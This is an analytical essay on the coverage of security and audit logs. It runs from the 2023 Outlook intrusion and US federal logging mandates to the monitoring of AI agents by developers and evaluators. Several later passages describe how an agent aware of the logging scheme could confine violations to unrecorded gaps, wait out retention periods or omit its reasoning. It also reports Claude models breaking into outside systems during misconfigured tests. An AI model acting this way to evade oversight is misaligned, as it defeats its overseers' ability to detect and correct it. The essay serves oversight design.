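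A filter can also discard the evidence needed to recognise suspicious conduct. The State Department noticed the intruders because an unexpected program was reading its mail. CISA and the FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) explains that the department could tell the program was unexpected because it had a baseline of normal activity. An overseer who keeps only suspicious entries has no such baseline once normal activity changes.

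If the log keeps a random share of entries, the agent doesn't know where the gaps are, provided it can't predict the draw. Keeping every twentieth entry fails this condition because the agent can count entries and work out which ones will be kept. Keeping the transactions whose numbers end in 7 also fails if the agent can influence the numbers. Random sampling can still catch unintentional faults that recur. At 5% coverage, a fault that occurs 100 times has a 99.4% chance of leaving at least one entry, while a fault that occurs once has only a 5% chance.

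The overseer can also combine these methods by keeping everything suspicious and a random 1% of the rest. An intruder who takes 40 ordinary-looking actions would then have a 33% chance of having at least one of them recorded. If somebody reads the random sample closely, the overseer can also use it to estimate how much misconduct the filter misses.

### What 5% coverage leaves of an incident

Suppose the agent gains 1 from a violation in some channel if the overseer doesn't record it, and loses 19 if the overseer does. The deterrence threshold is then 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Recording slightly more than 5% of entries at random is enough to deter the agent, and the overseer avoids storing about 19 entries in 20.

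Suppose somebody breaks in anyway and takes 40 steps, from using a stolen password to copying the last file. At 5% coverage, the record contains two of those steps on average. The step that shows how the intruder got in has a 5% chance of being recorded. The chance of recording both steps in a given consecutive pair is 0.25%, so an investigator can rarely tell how one step led to the next.

The overseer could instead keep 5% of *sessions*, recording everything that happens in each one. If all 40 steps take place in one session, the two methods compare as follows:

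| | Random 5% of actions | Random 5% of sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of steps recorded | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of recording at least one step | 87% | 5% |
| Chance of recording all 40 | about 10⁻⁵² | 5% |

Sampling individual actions is much better for detecting that something happened. Sampling whole sessions usually misses the incident entirely, but when it does capture one, it makes it easier to work out what happened. The overseer can also keep everything for a month and then delete part of it, saving the complete record if an alarm is raised in that time. An agent that knows about this schedule can try to avoid detection until the month is over.

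Coverage of 5% is also least likely to deter serious incidents. If the intruder expects to gain 100 instead of 1, the threshold is 100/119, or 84%. A foreign intelligence service that nobody can punish has a threshold close to 100%. Against such an intruder, a log is useful mainly for detecting the intrusion and finding out what was taken.

### A mailbox log sold as an extra

The hackers who read the State Department's email in 2023 were probably agents of this kind. They had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the digital tokens that identify a valid user, so their visits appeared authorised. The premium mailbox-access log was the only log CISA and the FBI knew of that would have exposed them.

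Even with the log, detection wasn't certain. State's alert rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have been normal. State ranked the alert as moderate but investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. If State had judged the log's value by past incidents, it might have cancelled the premium licence a month earlier.

State's purchase of the log also helped organisations that hadn't paid for it. State's call led Microsoft to investigate and find 21 other victim organisations, most of which only Microsoft could have identified. A customer deciding whether to buy the log would have no reason to count this benefit, so even one who correctly predicted the intruders' behaviour might have bought too little logging.

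Victims without the log had to rely on what Microsoft told them. The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June, eight days after the State Department first noticed something odd. State could count its losses, which came to about 60,000 emails. A victim on a cheaper plan could learn that intruders had entered an account, but could not tell from its own logs which messages they had read.

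Microsoft's own records also had gaps. It drew up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key, and nine months after the discovery it was still investigating. In September 2023 it published its most probable explanation, that the key had leaked in a file saved during a system crash. It had no logs showing this and found no such file, and it corrected the statement in March 2024 after repeated questions from the Board.

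The case is not evidence that the hackers preferred victims with poor logging. The Board doesn't report that they chose victims by licence. Microsoft assessed that they were collecting information for the Chinese government, which is enough to explain an interest in senior diplomats and the commerce secretary.

Federal News Network reported that on the day CISA and the FBI published their advisory, CISA expected to announce soon that customers could get critical logs without paying for the premium tier. After Microsoft made the change, CISA confirmed that federal civilian agencies had the expanded logs and published a playbook on using them. The Board recommended that all cloud providers include a minimum standard of logging at no extra charge.

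### The 2021 mandate

Federal agencies should have had the mailbox log before the intrusion. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Young's memorandum, M-21-31, in August 2021, after hackers had entered federal networks through SolarWinds software. The memorandum ranked each type of log from 0, the most useful for detecting threats, to 3, the least useful. Microsoft's audit logs with "Advanced Audit Features", an earlier name for the premium tier, were at level 0. Agencies had a year to collect all level 0 logs, but the Commerce Department still lacked the premium licence nine months after the deadline.

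It was far from alone. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), a review by the office that audits the government for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies missed the top tier:

| Tier | Logs the agency must have | Deadline | Agencies at this tier, August 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EL0, not effective | Some level 0 logs missing or incomplete | None | 17 |
| EL1, basic | All level 0 logs | August 2022 | 3 |
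| EL2, intermediate | Levels 0 to 2 | February 2023 | 0 |
| EL3, advanced | All levels | August 2023 | 3 |

An agency could be rated "not effective" for missing a single level 0 requirement in one part of the agency, so the rating doesn't mean that it had no useful logs. Level 0 was also so broad, filling the first fifteen pages of the catalogue, that it gave agencies little help in deciding what to do first. GAO told the State Department, among other agencies, to finish implementing the mandate, even though the department had the one log that exposed the intrusion and a rule for searching it. The tiers measured how much of the catalogue an agency collected, which is only loosely related to what it could detect.

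Agencies told GAO that they lacked staff and had technical trouble with logging. In May 2026, the recommendation to meet the logging requirements was still open for all 19 agencies that had received it.

### The 2026 replacement

OMB withdrew the mandate that month. Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, wrote that M-21-31 had improved agencies' basic capabilities but that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most of them. Under the new memorandum, M-26-14, agencies are to set priorities according to their own risks. The memorandum replaces the catalogue with eleven things that logs must make possible, such as identifying who performed an operation, which data they accessed or destroyed, and how an attacker got in.

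Agencies must keep their logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. This requirement lowers the minimum storage for an agency that logs 1 terabyte a day from about 910 terabytes to 365.

That saving carries a risk, because a patient intruder can stay undetected until the relevant logs have been deleted. Microsoft believes, without specific evidence, that the 2023 intrusion grew out of one in its corporate network between April and August 2021. When the State Department raised the alarm in June 2023, logs from that period would have been 22 to 26 months old. An organisation following the 2021 rules would still have had them, while one that kept logs only for the new minimum period would have deleted them at least ten months earlier.

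The new ratings also leave room for large gaps. To reach the "advanced" level, an agency must inventory at least 90% of the devices and software in a system and collect logs from at least 90% of that inventory, so it can qualify with logs from 81% of the system. An intruder can look for a device in the other 19%, although 81% might be enough to spot a common fault. The ratings have improved in one way. Agencies now report the share of their systems at each level, so a single weak system no longer gives the whole agency the lowest rating.

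In more detailed guidance published in August 2026, CISA warns that a connected log can still be useless in an incident because its entries arrive late, lack important details or have unreliable times, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. CISA also advises against putting everything into one expensive analysis system, and suggests moving data that nobody needs to search immediately to cheaper storage. *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) reported that agencies had to submit their logging plans by 18 November 2026. They have until 18 December to reach the lowest passing level and until July 2027 to reach "advanced".

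Vought's memorandum doesn't list any types of log that agencies may drop. Anyone can compare it with the old catalogue and see what OMB no longer requires by name, such as packet capture. But each agency decides in its own plan what to collect beyond the minimum. The plans go to OMB and CISA, and the memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish them. An outside intruder may therefore know how long agencies must keep their logs but not which logs a particular agency has cut, while the administrators who run those systems will know both.

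## Recording the actions of AI agents

AI agents now do some of the work on computer systems like these. An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness that carries out the model's actions. Its overseer is usually the company that runs it. The earlier results about channels, schedules and missing records still apply, but AI agents differ from drivers, firms and ship captains in ways that affect what is worth recording and who can check it.

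### Many actions, few readers

An AI agent can take a hundred actions on one task. If a company's agents complete 10,000 such tasks a day, they take a million actions. Reading the record of each action for ten seconds would take about 350 people working full time.

Capturing an AI agent's actions slows it down very little. Nian and colleagues tested a tool that stops each action before it happens, checks it against a set of rules and writes a signed entry. It typically added 8.3 milliseconds per action, while a model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Some of the researchers also built the tool, and they timed only 1,000 actions, but the delay would have to be many times longer to matter. The main drawbacks of recording an agent are therefore the storage and review it requires and the loss of privacy.

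A company can reduce the cost of review by having AI models read the records. Dai and colleagues gave three models the records of coding agents and asked what fault each agent had been working on. The models answered correctly in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But each model overstated the share of its evidence that came from anything other than the agent's own words, by between 18 and 55 percentage points. A model that confuses an agent's description of a test with the test's output could easily accept a false description.

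### Who writes the log

Dai and colleagues also used AI models to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. In all 16, only the harness writes the record. Thirteen keep nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three keep a log designed so that nobody can delete entries, but the harness still controls what goes in.

The harness, however, is ordinary software separate from the model. It logs what its programmers set it to log, and the gaps researchers have found so far look like design faults. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside log and found 33 that would mislead a reader. Nearly all of these came from the one harness that leaves out requests it has rejected.

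Delegation makes it harder to tell who was responsible for an action. Suppose one agent hands a task to a second, which uses another company's tool to fetch customer data. The log may show that the second agent fetched the data, but not that the first agent asked for it or why the second chose that tool. Nian and colleagues therefore measure the share of actions that an auditor can use the log to trace through the whole chain to whoever started it. The logging tool they tested recorded the last link reliably but not the earlier ones.

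Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives the overseer a kind of record she rarely has for people. But a model doesn't have to write its reasoning down, and the overseer can't record what it leaves out.

### Measuring what a log contains

Nian and colleagues define four measures of how much of an agent's run its log preserves:

- **Action coverage** is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all.
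- **Record fidelity** is the average share of the necessary details that the log contains, counting only the actions that appear.
- **Lifecycle coverage** is the share of the run's phases, such as a retry or an approval, that an auditor can identify from the log.
- **Gap burden** is the total length of the phases she can't identify, in steps or in time.

Suppose an AI agent answers a customer's complaint in five steps. A full entry for each step contains the type of action, its arguments (such as the query or the recipient), the result and the time.

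| Phase | Step | Details in the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look-up | Agent queries the customer database | 2 of 4 (no query, no result) |
| First attempt | Agent tries to send an email | None |
| First attempt | Mail filter blocks the email | None |
| Approval | A person approves a revised email | 4 of 4 |
| Sending | Agent sends the revised email | 4 of 4 |

Three of the five steps appear, and so do three of the four phases, so the measures are:

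- action coverage = 3/5 = 60%
- record fidelity = (2/4 + 4/4 + 4/4)/3 = 83%
- lifecycle coverage = 3/4 = 75%
- gap burden = 2 steps

The company can confirm from this log that a person approved the email. It can't tell whether the agent looked up only the customer who complained, because the query is missing. The log also doesn't show that the filter blocked an earlier version, so a retry after a refusal looks like a routine email.

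No single measure is enough. Suppose the company adds entries for the two missing steps but includes only the type of action and the time. Action coverage and lifecycle coverage rise to 100% and the gap burden falls to zero, but record fidelity drops to 70% because the average now includes two entries with little detail. A company that set a target for fidelity alone would have a reason not to add these entries.

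Lifecycle coverage can hide the size of a gap. If the agent tried to send the blocked email 500 times in a row, the first attempt would still count as one missing phase out of four, so lifecycle coverage would stay at 75% while the gap burden rose from 2 steps to 1,000.

All four figures depend on what the agent actually did, which can't be determined from the log alone. Nian and colleagues point out that an auditor may be unable to tell a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and consider this an open problem. In a test, researchers can keep a full list of the agent's actions from outside the harness, but in ordinary use the company needs a second writer to produce that list. A claim of "99% action coverage" therefore means little unless the company explains how it counted the missing 1%.

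The measures also give every action equal weight, so the missing 1% could be routine file reads or the only transfers of money.

### A thin record or a weak auditor

When an audit finds few violations, the overseer needs to know whether to improve the log or the auditor. Suppose an agent commits 100 violations. A thin log contains enough detail to identify 60 of them, and a full log contains enough to identify all 100. A strong auditor finds every violation that can be identified from the log, while a weak auditor finds 60% of those with either log.

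| | Thin log | Full log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong auditor | 60 found | 100 found |
| Weak auditor | 36 found | 60 found |

A strong auditor with an incomplete log and a weak auditor with a full log both find 60. The strong auditor needs a better log, while the weak one needs training or better tools. The overseer can tell which problem it has only by changing either the log or the auditor and keeping the other the same.

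The two results of 60 would also hold up differently if the agent adapted to the monitoring. If the agent knows which details the thin log omits, it can confine its violations to those 40 cases, and then even the strong auditor finds nothing. The weak auditor's result would fall in the same way only if the agent could predict what she overlooks. Even then, a better auditor could later read the same full log and find what she missed.

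*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of tests built around this problem to compare 72 methods of auditing AI agents, from simple rules to AI models. Some tests give the methods only the agent's settings before a run, some give the record so far during a run, and some give the finished record. Scores from different tests aren't comparable, because each test has its own data and scoring. But one set of tests keeps the runs, methods and scoring fixed, and varies only how much of each run the methods can see.

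In those tests, a method predicts which runs will fail. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores about 0.5. On 376 software tasks, the best method averaged 0.818 across four lengths of record, and the best score with the finished record was 0.850. On 660 customer-service tasks, the corresponding scores were 0.645 and 0.665.

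On the customer-service tasks, waiting for the whole record didn't help much, which suggests that seeing the record too early wasn't the main thing limiting the methods. The record could still be limiting them in another way, because the tests vary how much of the run a method can see, not how much detail each entry contains. If the entries omit arguments, even a complete record lacks that detail.

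A score can also reflect how the researchers built the test. In one of the six sources of agent settings, the permission the agent needed always came first in the list, so a rule based only on the order identified all 510 unnecessary permissions with no mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found and reported this flaw in their own data, but a buyer who saw only the perfect score might have thought the rule worked well for auditing permissions.

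### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that require AI systems to keep logs. Under Article 12, a "high-risk" system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, track the system's performance once it is on the market, and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

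An amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Whether an AI agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, so an agent that writes software inside a company may not be covered.

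Zhao objects that Article 12 doesn't say which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, or who should write them. In the log of the customer complaint, for example, the system recorded events automatically, but nobody can tell from them whose data the agent looked up. Technical standards could fill in the details, and two on logging were close to completion in September 2026. Another draft, on how AI agents identify themselves, lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. They include the action an agent requested but not the action's arguments, so a log could meet that minimum and still omit the recipient of an email.

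It is also unclear whether recording only a sample of events would satisfy the logging rules. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures to comply with these rules into five types, one of which covers systems that log only by hand or only a sample of events. If regulators agree, providers of high-risk systems will have to record all the required events, and can use random selection to save money only when they review the logs.

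International guidance goes further than the Act on what logs should contain. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, experts from AI companies, universities and government institutes set out ten principles for managing AI agents. One is auditability, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. Under the guidance, developers should log an agent's inputs, actions with their arguments, results and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. Companies that use the agents should protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever coordinates them should make sure the separate logs fit together.

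This would have preserved the missing database query. But the guidance on auditability leaves logging to the companies that build and run the agent. It relies on tamper protection, which secures the entries in a log but doesn't ensure that the log is complete. Rejected plans can be recorded only if the model writes them down.

### What developers disclose

AI developers use their own models heavily, and some publish reports on the risks. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* distinguishes monitoring that reviews records afterwards from controls that block an action as it happens. It argues that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer doesn't want, is more likely to cause a catastrophe through Anthropic's own use than through customers' use.

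*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the report, states that Anthropic's after-the-fact review of its own AI use did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, and that one incident left no monitoring record to check. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists among the disclosures a case of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

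Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended the review to "most other forms" of internal use of its most advanced agents. "Most" could mean 55% or 95%, and even 95% coverage would miss the most important sessions if the other 5% were the ones with access to sensitive systems. A more useful disclosure would give separate figures for each level of access, and would distinguish the share of sessions that the company records from the share that anyone reads.

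That distinction mattered in four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had set up the tests wrongly and the models were online. Anthropic had kept the transcripts. It began reviewing them on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months.

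*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's review first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. That search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth, from January. Anthropic noticed the omission only in August, while it was gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. If it had kept its records for just six months, the minimum under Article 19, it could already have deleted the transcript of the January incident.

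Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about the kind of incident the scan was built to find, but less informative about other kinds, because the remaining 98% received no further review.

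### METR's review

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems as an outside evaluator. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, METR said a pilot test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had uncovered several new weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

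METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They give less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

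Jurkovic and colleagues based this judgement only on the internal version of the risk report and call their review relatively lightweight, so they didn't test the monitoring or inspect its logs. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. Its feedback led to small changes that didn't alter any conclusions.

The review still shows why outsiders can't rely on the published version alone. A developer has a good reason to keep the details of its monitoring secret, since they might help somebody avoid it, but secrecy can also make the monitoring look better than it is. Giving a trusted outsider access to the details avoids both problems. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but can't veto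 it.

### Planning for errors or for an adversary

Companies and some of their critics disagree more about what companies should prepare for than about whether these gaps exist. One view is that gaps in the records of today's AI agents matter mainly because they hide honest errors. The known cases support this view. A harness dropped requests because of how its programmers wrote it, and somebody connected a test to the internet by mistake. At Anthropic, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That was a gap in blocking, not recording, but it shows how long a company can overlook a missing safeguard when nobody is hiding anything. Even in the four break-ins, Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

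If errors are the main problem, the company should concentrate its reviews where past errors were most common, as an overseer would against accidents.

The opposing view is that companies should already design their coverage for an agent that responds to it. Its supporters can point out that the known cases come from records that somebody kept and read. Successful concealment wouldn't appear among those cases, so its absence is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low also weakens as models improve.

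Deterrence is harder to plan for than in most of the earlier examples, because a company can't fine a model. It can retrain the model, restrict it or shut it down, but these measures deter the model only if they interfere with something it is trying to achieve. Otherwise the records are useful mainly for discovering and stopping misconduct, as they are against a foreign intelligence service.

Researchers have begun to study how to divide a limited audit budget when an AI system may be working against its overseer. Moving some reviews to tasks where errors are rare would give some protection against such a system, but the reviews would find fewer errors overall. Suppose a company can review 100 tasks a day. Its agents complete 10,000 coding tasks, of which 1% contain an error, and 10,000 data tasks, of which 0.1% do. Reviewing only coding tasks would find one error a day on average, and moving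 20 of those reviews to randomly chosen data tasks would reduce that to 0.82.

The company finds 18% fewer errors, but it now reviews 0.2% of the work that it previously never reviewed. If an agent misbehaved in 1,000 of a day's data tasks and couldn't predict which tasks would be drawn, the company would have an 88% chance of reviewing at least one of them. The chance would be only 0.2% if the agent misbehaved once. Random review therefore takes little effort and protects against repeated misconduct, but it gives almost no protection against a single serious act. The company has to review every action that could do great damage at once, preferably before the action takes effect.

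The choice between the two views is more urgent for recording than for review, because a company can later change what it reviews but can't recover a session it never recorded. Anthropic, for example, searched transcripts from earlier in the year for something it hadn't looked for at the time. Capturing an extra action takes few resources, and a second writer exposes programming faults as well as deliberate omissions, so it is useful even if no model ever tries to hide anything. This favours designing the records now for an agent that responds to them, while directing most reviews at known errors. The drawback is a larger store of sensitive data, which the company has to protect and eventually delete. Late reviews also mean that some harm may be found too late to undo.
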